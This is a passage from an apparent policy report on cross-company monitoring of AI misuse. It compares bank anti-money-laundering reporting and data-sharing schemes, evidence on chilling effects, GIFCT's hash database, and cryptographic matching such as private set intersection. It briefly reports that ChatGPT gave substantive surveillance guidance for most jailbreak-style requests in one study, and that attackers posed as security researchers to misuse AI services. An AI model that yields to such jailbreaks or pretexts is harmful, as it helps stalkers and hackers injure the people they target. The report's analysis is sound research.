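In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate had applied to all the reports, about 25,600 would have led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts.

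The other 96 percent may still have been useful. A good report contains the names, accounts and reasons for suspicion, so an investigator can often use it without contacting the bank. A report that seems unimportant when it is filed may help identify someone years later. The threat of reports also makes criminals change their behaviour. Officials told GAO that people who avoid the cash threshold often do so clumsily, which makes them easier to catch. Banks also have an interest in showing that their expensive reporting work is wasted.

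A better test would be to trace what happened to each report in a random sample. Few agencies could do this now, since only an estimated 13 percent track their use of cash reports. A 2020 law required the collection of statistics on the value of bank reports. Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testified for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the required figures could not be found. That is slightly too harsh, because GAO says the Justice Department has sent reports to the Treasury since 2022, though the second had no figures on what cash reports achieved. Another audit, GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), also called for better information on whether federal efforts work.

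Banks have an incentive to report too much because they can get into trouble for filing too few reports. In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its monitoring and reporting. Butler quotes Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, who doubts that any bank has ever got into trouble for filing too many reports. Anthony complains that banks file reports merely because they are unsure where a customer got some money or because a transaction fell below $10,000.

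AI may make this worse. Some banks have begun using AI agents that examine a case, decide whether to report it and write the report. Butler expects this to increase filings over the next two to four years without necessarily making them better. AI companies with a duty to report users could automate this work from the start.

### More crimes, more industries and smaller sums

The Bank Secrecy Act now serves many purposes that Congress did not have in mind in 1970. Congress made money laundering a separate crime in 1986 as part of the war on drugs, and added the financing of terrorism after the September 11 attacks. FinCEN now lists fighting drug cartels, putting pressure on Iran, and combating fraud and the sexual exploitation of children among its priorities for using the data. Most of these additions are easy to defend individually, and Congress made several of them openly, but someone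 opening a bank account in 1970 could not have foreseen how the data would be used.

The system also grew to cover more industries. According to a proposal from FinCEN (2026), the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes cover 11 kinds of business, including casinos, insurance companies and jewellers. Investment advisers are due to follow in 2028, and a July 2025 law extends the system to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

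The forms also collect more information about each person. When FinCEN redesigned the cash report, it added optional fields for gender and type of industry because investigators had said this information would be useful. Filers then gave the customer's gender in 77 percent of reports, but GAO estimated that about 60 percent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used that field. Some banks record the details of people who deposit as little as $500, in case later deposits that day take the total past $10,000.

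Since 2014, banks have also had to file reports about marijuana businesses that are legal in their state but not under federal law. Butler notes that after 12 years there is still no clear public account of whether these reports have helped law enforcement.

FinCEN made the biggest single cut to the cash threshold in March 2025, using an existing power to issue temporary local orders. It told money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transfer shops, in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than $200, one-fiftieth of the normal threshold. FinCEN said it was acting against drug cartels, but the order would also have applied to many families sending money to relatives. Federal judges in Texas and California blocked the order for businesses that sued. In September 2025, FinCEN replaced it with one that set the limit at $1,000.

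Officials have also encouraged banks to look at lawful purchases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, FinCEN circulated material suggesting that banks search payments for words such as "TRUMP" and "MAGA", according to an investigation by the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee. FinCEN also distributed a bank's slides, which treated purchases from sporting goods shops as possible signs of a future gunman. The committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) says that federal agencies increasingly work with banks to get private financial information, "often without legal process".

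These findings come from one party's staff, and investigators had good reason to search for people who had attacked the Capitol. But such searches could also return a huge number of customers who had only bought fishing rods or supported a candidate. Searching prompts for a similar list of words would be at least as easy, and prompts reveal much more about a person's opinions than payments do.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to "fundamentally reform" the programmes that banks and other businesses must run. The stated aim is to produce better results for law enforcement, and FinCEN would get a larger role in supervision. The reform could reduce needless reports if examiners stopped punishing trivial omissions, but it concerns businesses' internal programmes, so it would not raise the $10,000 threshold or require a warrant for searches. The public could comment until June 9, and FinCEN does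 not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

### Account closures

A customer can lose their account over a report that the police never read. After filing several reports about someone, a bank may decide that the account is no longer worth the trouble or the risk of a fine. Banks and regulators call it de-risking when a bank turns away whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. In a survey published in 2018, GAO estimated that almost 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over a three-year period for reasons related to money laundering risk.

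Charities that send money to war zones have similar difficulties. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profits, found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banking services, such as delayed transfers. Some of the closures and delays probably stopped criminals. But banks are not allowed to reveal suspicious activity reports, so an innocent customer often gets only a vague letter and has no real chance to answer the suspicion.

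Other people avoid banks altogether. A 2021 federal survey cited by GAO found that wanting more privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account.

### How American banks share information

Money launderers split transactions between banks for the same reason attackers split a task between AI services. Each bank sees payments that look ordinary, and the crime is visible only when the payments are viewed together. Section 314 of the PATRIOT Act gives American financial institutions two ways to share information.

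Under Section 314(a), investigators start with named people or companies whom they reasonably suspect, on credible evidence, of money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN sends the names to financial institutions, which search their own records and reply if they find a match. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects. The 13,887 institutions where it has contacts returned 64,259 matches, an average of more than nine per subject. Other customers' records stay at their banks. AI companies could answer questions about a known attacker's email address or payment card the same way, without building a shared database.

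Section 314(b) lets institutions share information directly with each other. They must register with FinCEN and may share only to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorism. In return, the law gives them a safe harbour, which is protection from lawsuits over the sharing. A bank can ask another bank about a customer without proof of a crime. This safe harbour covers information about particular customers, so it goes further than the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share threat indicators.

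Legal protection alone does not seem to have made sharing routine. More than 7,200 institutions have registered for the system, but only about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned it in the 2025 fiscal year. The true share could be higher, because some institutions may use shared information without mentioning it in a report.

### Pooling everyone's payments in the Netherlands

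Five Dutch banks, ING, ABN AMRO, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and Volksbank, came much closer to cross-platform monitoring when they set up a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, in 2020. The banks sent the company their business customers' transactions, with the customers' names and account numbers replaced by codes. Its software searched the combined data for patterns that no bank could see alone, such as money that passed through several banks and returned to where it started. The company then alerted the banks involved, which could look up the customers and investigate them.

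A planned law would have extended joint monitoring to private customers' payments above €100. In October 2022, the Dutch data protection authority objected that this would amount to mass surveillance on an unprecedented scale. It argued that monitoring nearly everyone's payments was out of proportion to the goal, and that innocent people could lose access to banking. Replacing names with codes did not resolve this objection, because the system was meant to lead banks back to particular customers. L33tz, in *Human Rights in Finance Sues Dutch Central Bank Over AML*, reported that a Dutch foundation had also sued the central bank for failing to protect bank customers' data.

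The project ended because of a new European regulation against money laundering, most of which applies from July 2027. Broadly, it lets banks exchange information about customers only when there are signs of higher risk, which rules out pooling everyone's transactions to look for such signs. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* described press reports from February 2024 about the conflict. O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind the company down and explore a model that would comply with the new law.

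The closure was a legal defeat, so we can learn little from it about whether the method worked. There seems to be no public count of the criminals the joint company helped to catch or the innocent businesses it flagged. The company was the best-developed attempt to pool ordinary customers' data among competitors, but after about four years it left little evidence for AI companies to learn from.

### Sharing after warning signs in Singapore

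Singapore chose a narrower design. In April 2024, its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a platform called COSMIC with six large banks. According to MAS (2024), a bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows objectively defined warning signs. Sharing is voluntary and began with three risks in business banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

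Rajah & Tann's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information* (2024) explains that banks can share a customer's information through COSMIC only if the customer shows several red flags and the case meets set thresholds. The rules also cover former customers and people who have only applied for an account. MAS gives the exact red flags and thresholds to the banks privately so that criminals can't work around them, according to Rahmat Lim's *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*. This secrecy is sensible, but it means that customers cannot check whether the rules are fair.

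A bank can ask another bank about a customer, send it information unprompted, or put the customer on a watchlist that all the participating banks can see. Under the original plan, a bank would have to ask the customer to explain the red flags as part of its assessment (Allen & Gledhill, 2021). This would give the customer some chance to clear up a mistake, although MAS advises banks not to tell people that they are on the watchlist.

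In the first year, the participating banks filed an additional 461 suspicious transaction reports (Singapore's equivalent of suspicious activity reports), involving about US$1.2 billion. They also closed 1,152 accounts and put another 91 customers under closer watch. These figures come from *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Sun (2026) adds in *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* that the shared information exposed two suspicious networks.

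The two networks are the best sign that sharing revealed something the banks would have missed on their own. The other figures are for suspicions, not proven crimes. The banks closed about two and a half accounts for every additional report, perhaps only because suspects had several accounts each, or perhaps because some customers lost accounts on weaker grounds. A count of customers who later cleared their names would help show which explanation is right.

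The table compares the three ways in which banks share information with one another.

| | Section 314(b), United States | Transaction Monitoring Netherlands | COSMIC, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Customers whom a bank asks or warns others about | All business customers of five banks, under codes | Customers who show several red flags |
| What starts the sharing | A bank's concern about possible laundering or terrorism | Nothing; banks sent transactions routinely | Defined signs and thresholds |
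| Who looks for patterns | Each bank | A joint company | Each bank, using what others share |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Closed | In use and expanding |

Under COSMIC's rule, banks share nothing if a launderer divides the money so well that no bank sees enough red flags. The Dutch system was meant to catch this kind of laundering, and an attack split finely among AI companies would raise the same problem. Encrypted joint analysis might let companies search for such patterns without exposing everyone's records, but an exchange that uses readable data has to choose between the COSMIC and Dutch designs.

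For AI companies, COSMIC's design is the better starting point. It would leave most customers out, and a rule based on warning signs could probably have covered the accounts behind GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach. But good warning signs may be harder to define for AI than for banking, because criminals and software developers often make the same requests. AI companies would also need to limit the consequences of a match on a shared watchlist.

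MAS will expand COSMIC to more large banks and more kinds of financial crime over the next two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS intends to weigh wider sharing against the risk of unjustified account closures and the need to protect customers' information.

Singapore is also testing broader data pooling outside COSMIC. Chia (2026), in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*, said that MAS, the police, a government technology agency and five banks were examining whether AI models trained on data from several banks and public bodies detect scams better. MAS, which Chia heads, expects the findings in 2027 and will use them to help decide whether to set up a permanent system for pooling the industry's data.

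## Effects on privacy, speech and fair treatment

Monitoring AI agents exposes more about people than monitoring their payments does. A bank's records may show that a customer paid a clinic, while the records of the agent that booked her appointment may also contain the symptoms she described, the message she drafted to her employer and her reasons for choosing that clinic over a nearer one.

### What AI conversations contain

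*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed real conversations between users and commercial GPT models. Information that could identify someone appeared in 48 percent of translation conversations and 16 percent of those about editing code. People probably paste in a whole letter or work file without thinking about the names in it. Software that removes identifying details would not solve the problem, because users also discussed their sexual preferences and drug habits at length.

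*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found identifying information in 106 of the 200 ChatGPT conversations it examined closely. The researchers deliberately picked more conversations likely to contain it, so the overall share is probably lower. The users had saved these conversations with a browser extension and may not have expected them to appear on a public website. AI developers have since trained other models on the collection.

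Agents need more access than chatbots do. *AI Snitches*, an open letter from the American digital-rights group Fight for the Future, gives the example of an agent that books a holiday rental for a group of friends. The agent needs the user's messages to learn what everyone wants, as well as calendars, a payment card and passwords. The friends never agreed to this access. If one of them needs a ground-floor room after an operation, the agent's log may record the operation as the reason for its choice.

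Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82 percent called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it more sensitive than emails or political views, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

### Evidence for chilling effects

The best-known study of chilling effects, published by the law scholar Penney in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2016, uses Wikipedia page views. Penney found 48 Wikipedia articles matching terms, such as "dirty bomb", that the US Department of Homeland Security listed under "terrorism" when it monitored social media. He compared the articles' monthly views before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA became public. The data covered 32 months and more than 81 million views.

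Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or by about 19 percent. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted this model:

monthly views = starting level + (monthly growth × months since the start) + sudden change in June 2013 + (change in growth × months since June 2013)

Fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so he also ran the analysis without it. The table gives the estimated sudden change for different groups of articles.

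| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | down more than 30% |
| The same without Hamas | down about 24% |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | down about 26% |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics, without outliers | down about 19%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | down about 15% |

The fall in views across all of Wikipedia could explain more than half of the fall for terrorism articles, which leaves about ten percentage points as a possible chilling effect. The gap between the 30 most sensitive articles and the domestic security articles is only about seven points. The longer trend is better evidence. Without the Hamas article, the terrorism articles went from gaining about 41,000 views a month to losing about 26,000, while Wikipedia as a whole kept growing. But the trend did not change significantly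 when the Hamas article was included.

Penney could not have a true control group, since the news reached everyone at once. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later drop look larger. Still, the study measured what people did, which surveys cannot do. Penney also cites a separate study that found Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent.

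Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news. In a 2016 study of 224 American adults (Social Science Space, 2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University examined how a reminder of government surveillance affected willingness to share political opinions online. According to Reason (2016), people who thought they held a minority view were less likely to comment, and so were people in the majority who considered government surveillance necessary.

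*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. They received 19 news items on sensitive subjects. For each item, each participant was randomly assigned either a version about data collection or one that left it out. For example, one version covered a new abortion ban, and the other covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because of such a ban.

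After reading about data collection, participants felt slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online than they otherwise did, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of feeling comfortable searching for information fell by 13 percent, and the odds of feeling comfortable disclosing something personal fell by 23 percent. People who happened to receive more of these articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable overall than those who received fewer, but this comparison was weak because most participants received a similar number. The experiment also mainly measured comfort, and the paired articles sometimes differed in more than their treatment of surveillance.

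Several other studies found little or no chilling effect. According to the overview by Festic and colleagues, teaching 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. After Germany passed a law against online hate speech, the share of deleted comments on ten large Facebook pages rose slightly for two months, but a study of more than seven million comments found no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but responded by managing their privacy more carefully and becoming more politically active.

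Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, a less free country, and reminded some of them of government surveillance before asking sensitive questions. The reminder made people about three percentage points less likely to answer those questions. Assuring other participants of their privacy had no effect, which suggests that a promise alone does little to make people speak more freely.

Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer surveyed 898 Swiss internet users for *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (2026) and found that those who noticed more data collection also reported holding back more. They note that effects in this field tend to be small. A survey like theirs cannot establish which came first, since cautious people may notice data collection more often.

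Evidence about chatbot users is mixed. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot could flag them. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) is a small study of a tool that helps users spot private details in their prompts. Seven participants said taking part had made them more careful.

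But *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that most participants did nothing to protect their privacy and almost all shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats, which found that even people who knew a lot about the data these bots could access typically kept using them. Tran and colleagues likewise found a "stark disconnect" between their respondents' concerns and behaviour.

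Surveillance seems to discourage some lawful activity, usually by a small amount per person. A three-point effect would still matter on a service with hundreds of millions of users. People can hold back only if they know about the monitoring, so a secret system might have no chilling effect. But users would then keep confiding in the service without the chance to decide what to keep private.

### How a shared list spreads a mistake

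A person whom one AI company bans by mistake can usually go to another. A shared list of banned users could take away that option. Suppose four companies each wrongly ban one customer in 1,000. If their mistakes were unrelated, someone who used all four would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing every account:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

If each of the four companies copied the others' bans, a mistake by any one of them would shut a person out of all four, and the chance of this would rise to about one in 250. An estimate of the chance without sharing is too low if it treats the companies' mistakes as unrelated, because similar monitors misread similar behaviour. Even so, sharing would make a ban from all four far more likely. For someone who needs AI tools at work, that could be as serious as losing a bank account.

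The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies run together, has long maintained a shared database of hashes, which are fingerprints of images, videos and documents that members regard as terrorist or violent extremist. The database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). GIFCT had 39 members by then, including Anthropic, which joined that year.

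When a member finds such material on its platform, it can compute the hash and add it to the database if the material meets GIFCT's criteria. GIFCT can add hashes too. Other members compare new uploads with the list. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal is not automatic. The database contains no information about users, which makes it much less dangerous than a list of suspect accounts, where each entry would be an accusation against a person.

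Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can see the entries. Members can say whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2 percent of hashes had feedback at the end of 2025. Most of it was positive, which may mean that the list is accurate or only that members tend to comment on entries they agree with. The share was also about 2 percent a year earlier, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025), even though GIFCT was working to increase participation. The *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes GIFCT's work with START, an American terrorism research centre, on recommendations to improve transparency and accuracy.

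The criteria for including material in GIFCT's database have widened. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' recordings of their own violence, and it later added their manifestos and other propaganda. About 92 percent of hashes now carry a label for a type of behaviour, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. It takes more judgement to decide whether a video glorifies an attack or documents it than to check whether a group is on a list.

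GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal moderation decisions. A user can ask a video platform to restore a clip, but restoring it does not by itself remove the hash that other platforms use. GIFCT's reasons for removing hashes include a company's own review, comments from another member and new information. They do not include a successful user appeal, although one could prompt a company to review its entry. Sometimes nobody can check the entry properly because the company has deleted the original material under its retention rules.

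AI companies could face the same difficulty. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a company that may keep flagged conversations for up to two years but the safety scores for seven. After a conversation is deleted at two years, the user could have a bad score for five more years, and nobody could compare it with what the user wrote.

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a partial remedy by letting users take disputes with online platforms to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three quarters of the centre's decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. This figure is not an error rate, because only users who disagreed with a decision applied, and it includes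 cases that platforms lost because they did not supply the content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) uses the term "default decisions" for rulings made in the user's favour because the platform did not provide the evidence. A shared list of AI users should follow the same rule, so that an entry expires if the company that added it cannot produce the evidence. The listed person should also be able to bring one appeal that binds every company using the list. Otherwise, someone could win an appeal against the company that made the mistake and still lose access to the other companies' services.

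### Who is likely to be flagged by mistake

Security researchers are the clearest example of people whom monitoring may wrongly block, because their work involves the same steps as an attack. Explaining this may not help them, since the attackers behind GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach also claimed to be doing security work. Brown and colleagues explicitly warned that their monitor could block legitimate defensive work. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how often researchers lose access.

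Journalists face a similar risk when they investigate extremists, hackers or surveillance, because a hash identifies a file but not why someone uploaded it. The GIFCT database has nearly 120,000 hashes linked to a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers showed in a video. A reporter or human-rights group that uploads the same footage as evidence could produce a match, and would then depend on a reviewer to recognize their purpose.

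Governments also appear to watch some of these groups on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) describes how American agencies increasingly use AI to follow what protesters, students and journalists post online. Its examples come from both sides of politics. In 2021 a Postal Service unit tracked posts on right-leaning accounts about protests against lockdowns, and in 2025 the immigration enforcement agency sought contractors to analyse the sentiment of social media posts. These cases suggest who might suffer if officials could also search AI agents' records.

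### What civil-liberties groups want

Campaigners disagree about how much monitoring is acceptable. Fight for the Future wants agents to run on the user's own device wherever possible, with only the user able to see the data. It also argues that the data should be exempt from subpoena. A company cannot guarantee that exemption for records it holds, but it can avoid keeping them. AI companies without those records would have little to contribute to a signal exchange, so the demand for on-device agents directly conflicts with the sensors that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose.

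The two sides agree that agents should identify themselves in some form. Fight for the Future wants every agent to declare itself in a chat, a weak form of agent identifier that would show the agent is a machine without revealing who uses it. It also wants people to be able to keep agents out of private conversations, and app developers to be able to block them completely.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, reach a similar position from political theory. They expect agents controlled by large platforms to collect as much information about users as a close friend would know, and to enforce the company's rules by stopping users before they break them. They would prefer agents that act only for their users and run on local machines or in an encrypted private cloud. However, such an agent would work for a stalker just as it would for a dissident.

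In an interview with Ball (2026) for *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Seth Lazar warned that language models "could just as easily be snitches". Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for the *Guardian*, argues that people were once protected to some extent because the NSA collected more than its analysts could use, but that AI can now read the material. Critics who opposed mass surveillance because it didn't work will need other arguments if it starts to work.

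Other groups accept some monitoring but want firm limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to stop police forces that receive federal money from using AI to score the opinions of whole populations. Police could still follow a suspect's public posts, and AI companies could still search for hackers among their own customers. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with human-rights assessments and regular reporting, but calls for such checks to be continuous. Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* treats surveillance as a threat to free speech as well as privacy, and cites the search study and Stoycheff's experiment.

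### The liberty of victims

Supporters of monitoring can reply that misuse of AI also invades privacy. A woman whose former partner uses an agent to track her phone loses her privacy, and may stop speaking freely or meeting friends. People also lose privacy without their consent when a hacker uses an agent to steal their records from a tax office. Policymakers who count only the harm done by monitoring would overlook these victims.

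The tools for such abuse are easy to obtain. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested ChatGPT's public website with 110 requests in seven categories of harmful surveillance. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 40 of the 55 requests that used jailbreak techniques and 33 of the 55 in plain language. Its answers rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested ways to better protect privacy. The 60 percent success rate for plain requests is hard to dismiss, even though this was an exploratory study of one product.

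However, those 33 plain requests did not need to be split up or disguised. OpenAI could have refused them, or flagged them with an ordinary monitor, without seeing any other company's records. The victims of such requests therefore have a strong claim to better safeguards within each service, but a weaker claim to having everyone's records pooled. Even within one service, monitoring would require care, because a shelter worker who wants to know how stalkers track phones may type almost the same question as a stalker.

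## Comparing records without revealing them

Companies could look for a campaign that spans their services without sharing their records with one another. Cryptographers have developed ways to compare two lists, add up secret numbers or analyse encrypted data so that the participants learn little beyond the result. Most of these methods suit narrower tasks than searching everyone's conversations for suspicious patterns.

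### Why hashing protects little

The simplest way to disguise a list is to replace each entry with a code called a hash, as security companies do with files. The same entry always gives the same hash, and the entry can't be calculated directly from the hash. Two AI companies could hash the email addresses of users they had banned, exchange the hashes and look for matches.

But anyone who receives a code can hash guesses until one matches. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a paper about records at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, notes that Australians use fewer than 400,000 surnames and that a computer can hash them all in seconds. At a seminar for the bureau, the researchers ran through a directory of names to find the one that matched a volunteer's hash. They write that an input must come from at least 2<sup>128</sup> possible values (a 39-digit number) to resist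 this kind of guessing.

Phone numbers and payment card numbers fall far short of that. A ten-digit American phone number has at most 10 billion possible values, and one modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second with common hash functions. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, but at least the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves at most nine unknown digits, or a billion possibilities per issuer.

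An attacker can't try every possible email address but can start with ones that have already leaked. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) cites a study that submitted 10.4 million addresses from a data breach to eight social networks to find out who had accounts there. The paper's own experiments identified three billion WhatsApp accounts by trying phone numbers.

Companies can mix a secret key into each hash, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about the original record. However, every company that holds the key can still test guesses, so the method doesn't protect one company's customers from the other companies.

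### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries their lists share and almost nothing else. A common version uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method from the 1970s for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel.

Suppose two AI providers, North and South, have each banned some payment cards for hacking. North wants to know which of its banned cards South has banned too. They would proceed as follows:

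1. North and South agree on a hash function that turns each card number into a number they can multiply within a fixed system of arithmetic.
2. North chooses a secret number *a*, and South chooses a secret number *b*.
3. North raises each of its hashed cards to the power *a* and sends South the results.
4. South raises North's values to the power *b* and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own hashed cards to the power *b* and sends those in random order.
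5. North raises South's values to the power *a* and looks for matches. Since *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*, a card on both lists ends up with the same value.

In the table's example, *a* is 3, *b* is 5, and every result is the remainder after division by 47. Card Q is on both lists.

| Card and list | Hashed value | After the owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, North | 7 | 14 | 3 |
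| Q, North | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| Q, South | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| R, South | 6 | 21 | 2 |

North sees 25 twice, so it knows that South has banned card Q. It also learns that South's list has one other card, but not which one. South sees only 14 and 24, so it learns that North has two cards. With numbers this small, South could find North's secret by trying every power, so real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the secret.

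Designers can adjust who learns what. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a mutual version, in which an extra round of messages gives both sides the matches. It also lets an eavesdropper count the matches unless the companies encrypt the connection. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposed a version for comparing people's movements with those of infected patients, in which a user could learn either which places matched or only how many. In the example, South could hide which cards matched by shuffling North's values before returning them.

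South can't test guesses against the values it receives, because it doesn't know North's secret. But a dishonest North could put every possible card number on its own list and learn every number on South's. The providers would therefore need to limit the size of each list, and preferably have an auditor check that the entries come from real bans.

Private set intersection already works at commercial scale. *On Deploying Secure Computing* describes how Google uses a related method to measure advertising. One company knows who saw an advertisement, and another knows who bought the product and how much each person spent. The companies learn how many people appear on both lists and how much those people spent in total. According to *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions*, another account of the same work, the main cost is sending the data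 rather than computing with it.

AI providers would need to exchange little data. If each had a million banned cards and each masked value took up 32 bytes, they would exchange three million values, or about 96 megabytes.

The method could have found an attacker who used the same card at several companies. It would miss one who used a different card at each, because the basic version finds only exact matches. Some researchers combine the method with hashes that tend to give similar records the same code, but this also produces more false matches. Even a true match can mislead if the card was stolen.

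### Apple's plan for photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos stored in iCloud. It used a threshold version of private set intersection, which reveals matches only when there are more than a set number of them (Decentralized Thoughts, *The Private Set Intersection PSI Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System*, 2021).

Before uploading a photo, a phone would compute a fingerprint designed to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. It would compare this with fingerprints of images known to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*, the comparison would happen partly on the phone and partly on Apple's servers, and the phone would not have access to the result.

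Each match would give Apple one share of a key. Apple could not read the match results, or the reduced copies of photos that the phone uploaded with them, until it had enough shares from the same account. The principle is the same as in drawing a line through points. One point leaves the direction of a straight line open, a second fixes it, and a more complicated curve can require 30 points. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple planned to begin with a threshold of 30 images.

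Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could see the reduced copies of the matching photos. Educated Guesswork describes two further checks. A different fingerprinting method would filter out harmless images altered to cause false matches, and then an employee would look at the rest.

MacRumors reported that security researchers and the EFF feared governments would use the system for mass surveillance. Critics had few doubts about the encryption, but a government could order Apple to add pictures from a protest or a banned leaflet to the list, and the phone would search for them in the same way. Users could not have noticed, because the fingerprints do not show what the images depict. Apple replied that it would refuse such orders and would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries.

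Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 its director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. In effect accepting the critics' main argument, he wrote that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

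A threshold protects innocent people well if accidental matches are rare and unrelated to each other. Suppose one photo in a million matches by accident and someone stores 100,000 photos. They would have 0.1 false matches on average, and reaching a threshold of 30 by chance would be practically impossible.

Misuse monitors for AI make far more errors. At its strict setting, the clustering monitor built by Brown and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. At that rate, someone with 2,000 harmless conversations a year would get about 29 flags. A security researcher would probably get more, because the same kind of work would trigger the same mistake repeatedly. Threshold matching would therefore work much better with a list of known malware files than with suspicion scores.

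### Computing a joint answer

Matching requires a list of things to look for. Several companies can look for patterns that nobody has identified yet if they jointly analyse their data using secure multi-party computation, a set of methods for calculating a result from data that each participant keeps secret.

Suppose agents at three AI companies have tried to log in to the same hospital's network. Company A has recorded 4 failed attempts, B none and C 7. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two companies.

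| | Secret count | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 4 | 61 | 15 | −72 |
| From B | 0 | 30 | −48 | 18 |
| From C | 7 | −20 | 9 | 18 |
| Sum | 11 | 71 | −24 | −36 |

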